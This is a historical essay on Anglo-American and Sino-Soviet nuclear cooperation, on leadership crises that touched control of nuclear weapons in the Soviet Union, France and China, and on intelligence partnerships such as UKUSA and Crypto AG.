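The last two terms show how weak the British position was. Churchill disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the president considered fair, which answered Bush and Conant's suspicion. In the preamble, the two sides acknowledged that the United States was paying far more (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Still, Britain rejoined the project and gained a veto over use of the bomb.

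Canada joined as a junior partner. Churchill sent its prime minister, Mackenzie King, a secret copy of the agreement, and a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe, took a seat on the joint committee, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

The United States observed the consent clause during the war. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The promise was easy to keep because both governments wanted the same thing.

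### Why the wartime promises did not bind

Roosevelt and Churchill went further in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, where they agreed in an initialled note that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, neither country could now end the collaboration without the other's consent.

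Roosevelt had not consulted the people who would have to carry out this promise. A few days later he called Bush to a White House meeting with Cherwell. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush complained that the president seemed to have settled post-war atomic relations with Churchill without American advice. Bush had felt unable to say in front of Cherwell what he thought American policy should be. He recalled that Roosevelt had done much the same in 1943, when Bush had endorsed only the wartime exchange of information.

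Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the Hyde Park note. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a copy of what the United States had promised them. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the note with his reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

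They also had little material reason to honour it. Less than two weeks after Roosevelt's death, Stimson told Harry Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that the United States controlled the resources to build and use the bomb, and that no other nation could reach that position for some years. Britain had already made its wartime contribution but had yet to receive the help it wanted.

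Secrecy made the promises hard to renew. After Truman signed the 1945 memorandum on "full and effective cooperation", officials tried to replace the Quebec Agreement with a peacetime one. The Americans worried that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter would require them to register the new agreement publicly, just as the UN was discussing international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans replied that they would have to report that too, and the Canadian member supported them, according to Arneson.

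Attlee, who had succeeded Churchill as prime minister, tried to win Canada's support by urging Mackenzie King to take a strong position on what the memorandum meant. But Canadian diplomats told the Americans about his request, as Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, and the two weaker partners did not form a united front.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, made sharing much harder. McMahon's original bill allowed some international exchange of scientific information. But in February the public learned that a Soviet spy network had been operating in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the project in Montreal, later went to prison. Congress retitled the bill's tenth section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".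 Under the final Act, anyone who passed on restricted atomic data could face the death penalty.

Most members of Congress did not know they were overriding promises to an ally, because they did not hear about the Quebec Agreement until the following year. As with the private promises in Myerson's model, secrecy meant that breaking these carried little penalty. The wartime arrangements were still secret in January 1951, when Attlee told Parliament that the three governments had agreed not to reveal them and that American legislation now governed much of the relationship (Hansard, 1951). The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists no British publication of the Quebec text until 1954.

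However, publicity might have ended the promises sooner. Brown describes two "awkward skeletons" that came out in 1947, when Congress's atomic energy committee began to scrutinise policy. Britain had a veto over the American bomb, and it was receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while the American programme was short of it. Neither arrangement was likely to appeal to people who saw the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security.

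### Uranium and the 1948 bargain

Uranium was Britain's best remaining leverage over the United States. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate over raw materials, where they benefited, but much less so over information.

In November 1947 American officials met to plan talks that would clear up "present misunderstandings" and get the United States more ore, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). Bush later said, in *British Plutonium Production*, that the Americans had let the wartime relationship "fall into disuse" and reopened negotiations when their shortage of raw material became acute.

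The result was the modus vivendi of January 1948. The United States got most of the available ore from then on, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with the British veto. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, but only as far as American law allowed. The Americans interpreted these terms more restrictively than the British wanted.

In effect, Britain had given up its leverage in return for a promise. By the time Britain pressed for complete collaboration the next year, the United States had already achieved its aims and had less reason to agree.

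British ministers had decided not to depend on the Americans. At a secret meeting in January 1947, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly", and the government launched its own weapons programme. The following year Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was alarmed to "discover" that the British were working on plutonium and weapons. Bush replied that the American negotiators had always expected this. They had even allocated uranium on the basis of a report that listed two British reactors for making plutonium. Bush therefore did not think that Britain had defected, although Strauss, who knew less of the history, did.

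### Klaus Fuchs

The Soviet Union's 1949 bomb test gave the Americans a new reason to pool resources. At a meeting that December, an American official told the British and Canadians that any arrangement should aim to increase the three countries' collective atomic strength as quickly as possible, according to papers that Arneson sent out. *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, a press report from Papers Past, described a tentative deal in which the three would share secrets. Britain and Canada would give up any idea of making their own bombs, leaving production to the United States, and the Americans would no longer have to worry about their foreign uranium supply.

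In early February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and become a British citizen. He joined the British atomic project in 1941 and worked on the Manhattan Project from 1943. Intercepted Soviet messages led investigators to him. He confessed to giving the Soviet Union information he had acquired at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, about atomic and thermonuclear bombs. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

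Fuchs leaked secrets by his own choice, not a government's, but the Americans treated his betrayal partly as a failing of their British partner. The United States, Britain and Canada suspended their talks within weeks. *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, quoted one senator on the need to "take an inventory to see if we have any secrets left". Some of the senator's colleagues predicted new opposition to sharing weapons secrets with Britain and Canada. A chemist who had worked with Fuchs thought Fuchs could have advanced the Soviet timetable by a year.

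Historians disagree about how much difference the case made. Brown writes that it ended "any small prospect of a joint program" and quotes Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, who recalled that the talks were frozen for the rest of his time in office. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) agrees that the talks stopped but argues that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change, partly because the Americans knew they had spies of their own.

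These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the existing exchange from the proposed one. Brown also writes that Fuchs's confession terminated the modus vivendi, but Arneson, in a paper probably written for a summit in Bermuda in 1953, described it as still in force, with information flowing in all nine areas. Fuchs seems to have stopped the partnership from growing without ending it. Even without him, the proposed exchange would have faced the McMahon Act and a suspicious Congress.

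The British also failed to regain their say over the bomb's use. In December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it, according to Jessup (1950). The British had some reason to disagree after their experience with the Hyde Park note.

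### From the British bomb to the 1958 agreement

After returning to office in 1951, Churchill briefly considered having "the art rather than the article", the knowledge of how to make bombs but not the bombs themselves. Cherwell persuaded him that Britain should not rely on the Americans. In January 1952 Churchill visited Washington hoping to shame Truman's government into giving Britain a reasonable share, but he achieved nothing tangible.

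Britain tested its first bomb that October. The test did not restore the partnership either, and a month later the United States moved further ahead with a thermonuclear explosion. Britain feared both a Soviet attack and American recklessness that might provoke one, especially as American bombers had been based in Britain since 1948. In July 1954 Churchill recommended building a British hydrogen bomb, partly to restrain the United States.

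American attitudes softened slowly. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the Atomic Energy Act was unreasonably strict with allies, though Strauss, now his adviser on atomic affairs, was less generous. In 1956, as British bombers armed with a few atomic weapons came into service, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans. The two countries also tentatively agreed to put American missiles in Britain. The negotiations stopped during the Suez crisis that autumn, when the United States refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt, but resumed early the next year.

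In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower's who was now British prime minister, wrote to him to suggest "pooling our efforts". Within weeks Macmillan was in Washington, and Eisenhower publicly promised to encourage closer scientific collaboration. In 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Brown calls their first durable nuclear arrangement.

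Britain was still much weaker than the United States, but it now had bombs, aircraft to carry them and territory where the Americans wanted to put missiles. The Americans also had less to lose by sharing, since they could no longer stop Britain from becoming a nuclear power.

### Soviet help for China

Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology with China because sharing it might erode Soviet military superiority within the communist bloc, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. In October 1954 he agreed to help only with peaceful atomic energy. Soviet specialists helped to build a research reactor and trained Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the start to base a weapons programme on this help.

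Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that Khrushchev became more generous whenever he needed Mao's political support. In 1954 he was competing to succeed Stalin. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and in early July he sent an envoy to Beijing to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. When the Chinese asked again that month for help with new weapons, they received a favourable answer within weeks, after waiting more than six months for a reply to earlier requests. Rivalry among the Soviet leaders thus gave China bargaining power.

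Under the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help with designing a test site. This was far more than the United States had offered Britain since the war. But Soviet leaders refused to share anything more advanced than their 1951 bomb, and each weapons specialist was supposed to lecture only on his own part of it. A missile expert who was unsure what he could discuss had to ask Moscow. Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese negotiating team, concluded that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead.

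Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island off its coast held by Taiwan, without consulting the Soviets. Khrushchev publicly offered China nuclear protection, but he now feared that Mao could drag him into a war with the United States. The two countries also quarrelled over an American Sidewinder missile that had landed in China without exploding. The Chinese delayed handing it over for months, and when it arrived a crucial part of its guidance system was missing.

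Soviet officials began to stall. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model bomb, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. According to a Russian oral history, guards watched the model in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it.

The Soviet leaders refused in a letter of 20 June 1959, published by the Wilson Center as *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). They explained that they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and that the talks might collapse if the West learned that they were giving China a bomb. They added that China did not need the design yet, because it would take at least two more years to make the material for a bomb, and that Soviet weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in the meantime. In Meng and colleagues' terms, the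 Soviet leaders were offering China a benefit they could withdraw instead of power it could keep.

Shen and Xia think Khrushchev first meant this as a warning, because he went on supplying other military technology. But after the leaders quarrelled again in October, the Soviets slowed deliveries and told their specialists to reveal less. By 23 August 1960 all the nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them, although some quietly left documents for their Chinese colleagues. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

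Historians have long disagreed about whether the Soviet refusal of nuclear help caused the split between China and the Soviet Union or resulted from it. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009) treats the refusal as one of the most important causes. In Shen and Xia's account, disagreements over foreign policy came first and led Khrushchev to cut the aid. Both could be right, because the refusal also angered the Chinese leaders, who named their bomb project 596 after the date of the Soviet letter of refusal, June 1959.

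Shen and Xia also disagree with the historian Victor Gobarev about Khrushchev's motives. Gobarev describes him as a romantic believer in world revolution who helped China out of conviction, then stopped when he realised that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia's explanation, that he was repaying Mao, fits the timing of the 1957 offer better, but that timing is also their main evidence for it. Khrushchev could also have had both motives.

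### Why only one partnership recovered

The United States and Britain never completely stopped working together. Even in the worst years, they kept a joint committee, divided up uranium and exchanged some information. The Soviet Union and China had much less to rebuild from after Khrushchev withdrew Soviet help.

A shared enemy holds partners together only if they roughly agree on how to deal with it, and the two alliances also differed in this respect. Britain and the United States argued about China and Suez, but both wanted protection from the Soviet Union, and Sputnik made that more urgent. Khrushchev was trying to reduce tension with the West while Mao seemed willing to risk a war. In a 1957 speech in Moscow, Mao had said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist.

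The stronger partner's need for the weaker one also changed in opposite directions. By 1959 Khrushchev was secure at home and no longer depended on Mao's support, while in 1957 the Americans found a new use for British help. Though less flattering than friendship, this explanation also fits the uranium talks ten years earlier, when the United States became more cooperative once it wanted something.

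Friendship may have mattered too. Macmillan and Eisenhower had known each other since the war, and Britain gave the United States no reason to expect a nuclear attack. If Gobarev is right, Khrushchev did have reason to expect one from China. Gobarev's explanation also fits Kroenig's finding about military power, since the Soviet Union shared a long border with China. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

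### Whether exclusion delayed a second bomb

The United States' exclusion of Britain probably slowed British work on the bomb and made Britain more determined to finish it. Attlee complained that Britain was not getting the information its programme needed. But British scientists had already learned a great deal during the war, and they tested a bomb less than six years after the January 1947 decision to build one.

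It is hard to say whether Britain would have built a bomb if the Americans had kept sharing. British officials began planning for plutonium production in September 1945, before the McMahon Act, and Cherwell had opposed dependence on the United States since 1941. But Bevin argued for a British bomb to avoid an American monopoly, and Brown concludes that distrust of the United States was one reason Britain went ahead. The reported deal of December 1949 suggests that Britain might have accepted access to secrets in place of its own weapons. If so, exclusion may have helped create a second nuclear power in the alliance.

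In June 1959 the Soviets estimated that China would need at least two years to make enough material for a bomb, even with their help. If that estimate was sound, China could not have tested a bomb before mid-1961, and losing Soviet aid delayed its first test by at most a little over three years. The loss still damaged China's program. Of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had agreed to support, only nine were complete by September 1960, and nine others had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials.

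But Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it had signed with the Soviet Union, which covered nearly everything from uranium mining to weapons testing. They also think the withdrawal of Soviet help may have reinforced Mao's determination to have an independent arsenal. In July 1959 the Chinese leadership expected to need eight years to develop a bomb alone, but it took a little over five.

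Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a blunder. He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left the Soviet Union with no leverage over what China did next.

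## Case histories: leadership struggles inside nuclear-armed states

Rivals within one government may each have some control over its nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) find that severe political crises had affected control of nuclear weapons in four of the nine states they count as having built them: France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union. No one fired a nuclear weapon at a rival in any of these crises.

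One person may have custody of a weapon while another has the authority to use it. A guard may be unable to arm the bomb he is guarding, and a president with the launch codes may be unable to order a launch because he has no working telephone.

### Beria and the hydrogen bomb, 1953

After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria ran both the atomic programme and the interior ministry, which controlled the political police. His organisation probably had custody of the bombs too. After Beria's arrest, an official in the programme complained that Beria had done everything he could to keep the armed forces away from the weapon, according to Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*. It is less clear who could have authorised its use. An attack would presumably have needed the air force's bombers, so neither Beria nor the generals could easily have carried one out alone.

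Beria's colleagues arrested him on 26 June 1953, weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb in August. They may have known little about the test. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's designers, wrote in his memoirs that Georgy Malenkov, the premier, had known nothing of the thermonuclear work because Beria's staff kept it secret. At a Central Committee meeting in July, Malenkov accused Beria of arranging the test without telling the committee or the government. Malenkov boasted about the bomb a month later, according to Military Review's *Thermonuclear summer of 53*.

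This evidence is suggestive, but Malenkov was trying to justify an arrest and Sakharov was not a member of the leadership. The historian David Holloway reports some anxiety that Beria might use the atomic bomb, or threaten to, in a coup. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning any coup.

Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior secret police officer, thought that Beria fell mainly because the atomic programme had given him so much prestige. Torigian gives more weight to Beria's control of the police. Beria's colleagues suspected him of eavesdropping on them, though he denied ordering it. They also feared that he would use old files against them or have his guards arrest them if they openly proposed removing him.

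The plotters therefore turned to the army. They sent the commander of the Moscow military region, who supported Beria, to an exercise outside the city. Officers then arrested Beria during a leadership meeting and hid him in the Kremlin until about midnight, when 30 armed officers replaced the guards around the building. They later moved him to an underground bunker, and two tank divisions took up positions in the capital.

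Beria's control of the atomic programme did not protect him. He had no warning of his arrest, and could hardly have used a bomb against people in the same room. His role in the programme may have made his colleagues keener to remove him, though his control of the police probably gave them reason enough. He was also replaceable, since a new ministry took over the programme on the day of his arrest and the test went ahead without him.

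### The French device in the Sahara, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four generals led by Maurice Challe began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Farther south, at Reggan in the Sahara, a team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test.

General Jean Thiry commanded the unit in charge of the test device and reported to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission in Paris. De Gaulle's office had to approve each test, and Thiry then chose the exact day. But the base depended on Algiers for supplies, and it answered on local security to the commander of the Sahara region, who sided with the rebels.

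Tertrais, who wrote the volume's chapter on Algeria, has reconstructed the events. The team had postponed the test to 1 May because the device was not ready. De Gaulle moved the test forward after learning of the coup on 22 April. By the next day, Paris had ordered the team to detonate the device on or after the 24th. Challe telephoned Thiry and asked him not to. According to Yves Rocard, a leading scientist in the programme, Challe said of the bomb, "keep it for us, it will always be useful".

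Thiry hesitated for about a day. Pierre Billaud, the atomic energy commission's senior representative at the base, suspected that he was using a bad wind forecast as an excuse to wait and see who would win. The commission's staff urged Thiry to go ahead because the desert heat was making their instruments unreliable and they were afraid that the rebels might use the device to blackmail Paris.

Some soldiers at the Reggan base openly sympathised with the coup, so its commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. By one account, the team sent a heavily guarded but empty convoy to the test tower while an engineer drove the device's core there in his small Citroën. The team fired the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. Nobody at the base knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

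Writers on nuclear terrorism have often cited this as a case of a government destroying a bomb to keep it from rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins dismissed the story after talking to former French officials. Tertrais rejects both versions. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle recalled that he wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. If de Gaulle had feared that the rebels were about to capture the device, he would probably have ordered the team to destroy it at once. Instead, they waited for dawn, when they could take the best measurements. Thiry and the engineers do seem to have worried about losing it. These accounts come largely from interviews and memoirs many years later, so how much each motive mattered is conjecture.

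The evidence that the test was rushed is firmer. A classified French report, which later leaked, gives a yield of between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons, when the team had expected 6 to 18. Billaud blamed heat and blowing sand for a fault in the timing of the chain reaction, and said the team would normally have postponed the test.

The rebels would have struggled to use the device as a weapon. Its parts were in separate stores, and the machinery to assemble them was in the test tower about 50 km away. Seizing the base might have taken a regiment of 1,000 to 1,500 men, whom the generals needed in the coastal cities. Tertrais finds no evidence that they planned to seize it. Possessing the device would have been a great propaganda victory, but the coup was already failing for lack of support, and the explosion came too late to affect it.

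### China's nuclear bases in the Cultural Revolution

In China, the leadership struggle spread into the nuclear weapons programme. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and by September the engineers at Base 221 in Qinghai province had split into rival factions. The base had become the centre of Chinese nuclear weapons work around 1964, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

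In the volume's chapter on China, Stokes explains that a separate organisation, Base 22, looked after the finished warheads. Base 22 reported to the defence science commission, and the new missile force had no control over the warheads in peacetime. Mao and his premier, Zhou Enlai, had the final say over nuclear tests.

On 27 October 1966, China launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead over populated areas of its own territory. Stokes links the test to radical pressure to speed up the programme and says that some people thought it was unauthorised. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, argues convincingly that they were wrong. Zhou had chaired the March meeting that approved the test, and he and Mao later authorised it. The article usually cited as evidence that the test was unauthorised comes from the autobiography of Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme,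 and describes a careful approval process.

According to Kulacki, officials feared that the Red Guards, young radicals who were commandeering trains all over China, would cause a delay by taking the train due to carry the warheads to the test site. His evidence comes mainly from histories approved by the Chinese state, whose archives remain closed.

Nuclear sites faced more direct threats in early 1967. Stokes reports that a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy some of them and that Nie had the group intercepted. He also reports that in February Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. The volume's introduction dates the threat to around December 1966 and says only that Xinjiang's party leader "is believed" to have made it indirectly. If the story is true, Wang was trying to use a nuclear site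 as leverage over Mao, though it is not clear that this changed Mao's mind.

The government responded with force. On 23 February, soldiers in Qinghai's capital killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office from the Red Guards. On 5 March, Zhou authorised martial law in the province and put the army in control of the weapons factory at Base 221. By June the situation was calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb. Another test that December seems to have partly failed, possibly because of a hasty detonation.

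In October 1969, Mao's chosen successor, Lin Biao, put the army on a higher state of readiness, apparently without Mao's approval. Stokes speculates that the thought of Lin taking control of the nuclear weapons may have disturbed Mao, but gives no evidence that Lin tried to do so. By then officers had begun moving the main warhead store to the mountains of Shaanxi. Unrest in Qinghai may have been one reason, but the Soviet Union was also threatening China, and surveyors had picked out the new area as a possible site in 1958.

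According to Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, the authorities persecuted about 80 percent of the managers at China's nuclear weapons facilities and 90 percent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians between 1969 and 1971, despite their expertise. Wu Jilin, the director of the research and manufacturing base, was among those killed.

### Gorbachev's briefcase, 1991

In August 1991, a specialised directorate of the Soviet defence ministry had custody of the country's nuclear weapons. Three people had briefcases, known as Chegets, that connected to the launch control system: President Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Yazov and Moiseev supported the coup against Gorbachev that month.

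Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, draws on testimony that prosecutors collected after the August 1991 coup attempt against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers looking after Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase at his holiday home in Crimea lost contact with Moscow. The KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled his guards and telephones, and its chairman was one of the plotters. A general told the senior duty officer that the lines would be down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The next day the officers flew to Moscow with the briefcase, its memory erased. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours.

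It is still unclear what the plotters could have done with the other two briefcases. Sokov, who wrote the volume's chapter on the Soviet Union, believes both became fully functional once the president was out of contact. Their holders could then have raised the alert level and ordered retaliation if the early warning system detected an attack. He is not sure whether they could have launched without one.

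Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow deactivated both briefcases. The colonel in charge of the system testified that it could not work without the president's terminal. But Tsypkin cites a senior Soviet official who said that the general staff could retaliate without the president's permission. Both accounts therefore leave open the possibility of a launch in response to an attack or a false alarm.

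The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force were sceptical about the coup, and Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say the three agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the nuclear forces. The rocket forces' commander also lowered the alert level of the mobile missiles. He may have wanted to reassure Washington, or to bring the crews back to base where officers could supervise them.

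But the commanders may have had less control than this suggests. A former navigator told Sokov that on the morning of 19 August, specialist troops loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft near Khabarovsk, for the first time he could remember. The crews had to be ready to take off within an hour. The regiment belonged to the air force, whose commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup. If the navigator's story is accurate, the plotters were able to bypass Shaposhnikov. Research notes hosted by RESDAL quote an air force colonel who thought the army would have obeyed any order it received.

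The weapons do not seem to have affected the outcome. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led public resistance to the coup, which collapsed within days. Tertrais describes control of nuclear weapons as central to the plot, but Sokov considers it marginal, and the evidence fits Sokov's view better. The KGB's chairman later said that the plotters had cut the telephone lines to stop Gorbachev from calling Yeltsin or the American president. Sokov thinks the higher alert could have served as a warning to the West not to interfere.

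On 2 September, Gorbachev told the American senator Sam Nunn that he had "absolutely" kept control of the weapons. Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), and began work on what became an American programme to help remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Soviet and Russian governments took responsibility for the president's bodyguards and communications away from the KGB but, as far as Tsypkin knows, did not change the nuclear command system.

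### Why nobody used the weapons

The simplest explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to removing a colleague. The French generals wanted to keep Algeria and the Soviet plotters wanted to preserve their country, so a nuclear explosion would have destroyed part of what they were fighting for. This is consistent with Powell's finding that shifts in power are less likely to cause a fight when fighting would be very destructive. During an earlier revolt in January 1960, however, one of de Gaulle's ministers did suggest, apparently half in jest, using France's first nuclear device against the insurgents in Algiers.

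Rivals might be more tempted to use a technology that can target individuals. Beria's colleagues seem to have been more afraid that he could eavesdrop on them and arrest them than of the atomic bomb program he ran.

The weapons were more useful for bargaining and display, partly because of custody rules. Thiry's direct line to Paris let de Gaulle bypass the rebels. In China, a faction that won over the missile force would still have had no warheads. But such rules constrain people at the top much less, because they can change the rules or control the people who enforce them. The KGB, for example, separated Gorbachev from his nuclear briefcase without having to break any codes.

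This weakness is hard to remove because a nuclear state also wants to be able to retaliate if its leader is dead. Sokov points out that the backup arrangements that make this possible can also help plotters who isolate the leader. Requiring the president's consent for every launch would prevent this, but an enemy could then hope to prevent retaliation by killing one person.

The role of luck is harder to judge. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent. The behaviour of the Soviet service chiefs in 1991 broadly supports his conclusion. But Thiry wavered, and the rules did not guarantee that someone cautious would hold his post. The French and Soviet coups also collapsed within about three days, so the officers with access to the weapons never had to choose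 sides in a long civil war.

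## Case histories: jointly held ciphers, centrifuges and export controls

Partners building a bomb may wait years for it, and whoever finishes first may no longer need the others. Countries that jointly intercept messages, enrich uranium or restrict exports depend on each other's work continuously, so they lose something as soon as they quarrel. Several of these partnerships lasted for decades despite serious leaks.

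### The UKUSA agreement

In March 1946, five months before the McMahon Act restricted American atomic cooperation, the United States and Britain agreed to keep sharing almost everything they learned by intercepting and breaking foreign communications. They released the text of this UKUSA agreement only in 2010. Its main terms were:

- Each side would share all its work on foreign communications, and could hold something back only if the other agreed.
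- Neither would work with a third country on the subject until the other had agreed.
- Neither would tell a third country that the agreement existed.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. *The Five Eyes Book* (Vucetic, 2024) describes agencies that have long pooled their capabilities and expertise in fields from codebreaking to cybersecurity.

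Secrecy harmed the UKUSA agreement less than it harmed Roosevelt's atomic promises, because the intelligence officials who negotiated the agreement also carried it out and needed no new law to do so.

The members also divided the work by region. Radio signals are often easier to intercept near their source, and Britain had listening posts in places such as Cyprus and Hong Kong that the United States could not easily replace. By the usual account, Britain concentrated on Europe, Africa and the western Soviet Union, Canada on the Soviet north, and Australia and New Zealand on parts of Asia and the Pacific. Each member's work was therefore worth more when combined with the others', as in the earlier example of one holder with a scarce material and another with the people who can use it. But the dependence is unequal, because the United States has by far the largest budget and could manage without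 a small partner more easily than the partner could without it.

Members cannot easily tell what another member is withholding. It helps that the agencies place staff in each other's offices, and a partner that stopped covering its region would leave an obvious gap. Pooling also exposes everyone to the weakest member's security. The secret files that the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included many British ones, though the group also survived that leak.

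The United States once punished New Zealand without expelling it from the group. After New Zealand banned visits by nuclear-armed ships in the mid-1980s, the United States cut back the intelligence it supplied. But New Zealand kept running its listening stations for the group and gradually regained its access.

Canada received a more serious warning in February 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, reportedly told its finance minister that President Trump was considering removing the country from the Five Eyes (Lagassé, 2025, *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*). Lagassé, a Canadian defence scholar, found it hard to say how serious the threat was, but thought it wise to assume that Trump might carry out some of his threats, however self-defeating. Canada was still a member in 2026. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with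 the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes on them.

By September 2026 American allies were reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, was travelling widely to find partners who could reduce Britain's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026).

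This is only indirect evidence about UKUSA, since MI6 runs human agents and another British agency, GCHQ, handles signals. It matters mainly because mutual dependence probably best explains why the group has lasted so long. Members who build alternatives because they fear exclusion would suffer less if they were excluded, but they would also have less reason to stay.

### Crypto AG

West Germany was frustrated that it never gained admission to the Five Eyes, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The News. It shared a single company with the United States instead.

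Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to governments around the world. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, met the American codebreaker William Friedman at a Washington club, where they reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" (National Security Archive, 2020). This arrangement let the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decide which countries received machines it could break.

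When Hagelin retired in 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought his company for $5.75 million. Each held half the shares from 12 June, according to Crypto Museum. In an internal history quoted in the Daily Herald, the CIA boasted that customers were paying for machines that let at least two foreign governments, and possibly five or six, read their messages. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to over 51 million in 1975.

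The two owners quarrelled from early on. According to the CIA history, the Germans seemed preoccupied with profit, and the Americans kept reminding them that this was an intelligence operation. The Germans were uneasy that the Americans wanted to spy on all but their closest allies, including NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. Much of this comes from the American side, so it may be unfair to the BND. The two disagreed about spying on allies because West Germany needed its neighbours' goodwill more than the United States did, and would have suffered more if those neighbours had found out.

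Neither owner had much opportunity to cheat the other, because both took part in hiring, designing the machines and choosing sales targets. The staff were harder to control. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. One of Crypto's engineers, Peter Frutiger, had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him. The CIA was furious, because Frutiger had worked out the company's secret and the agency would rather have kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet.

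Another employee hastened the German exit. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know who owned the company, and held him for nine months. The BND paid about $1 million for his release, and the CIA refused to contribute. Bühler then told journalists about his suspicions. Officials in newly reunified Germany were losing enthusiasm for the operation, and in September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994. It kept the operation going until 2018.

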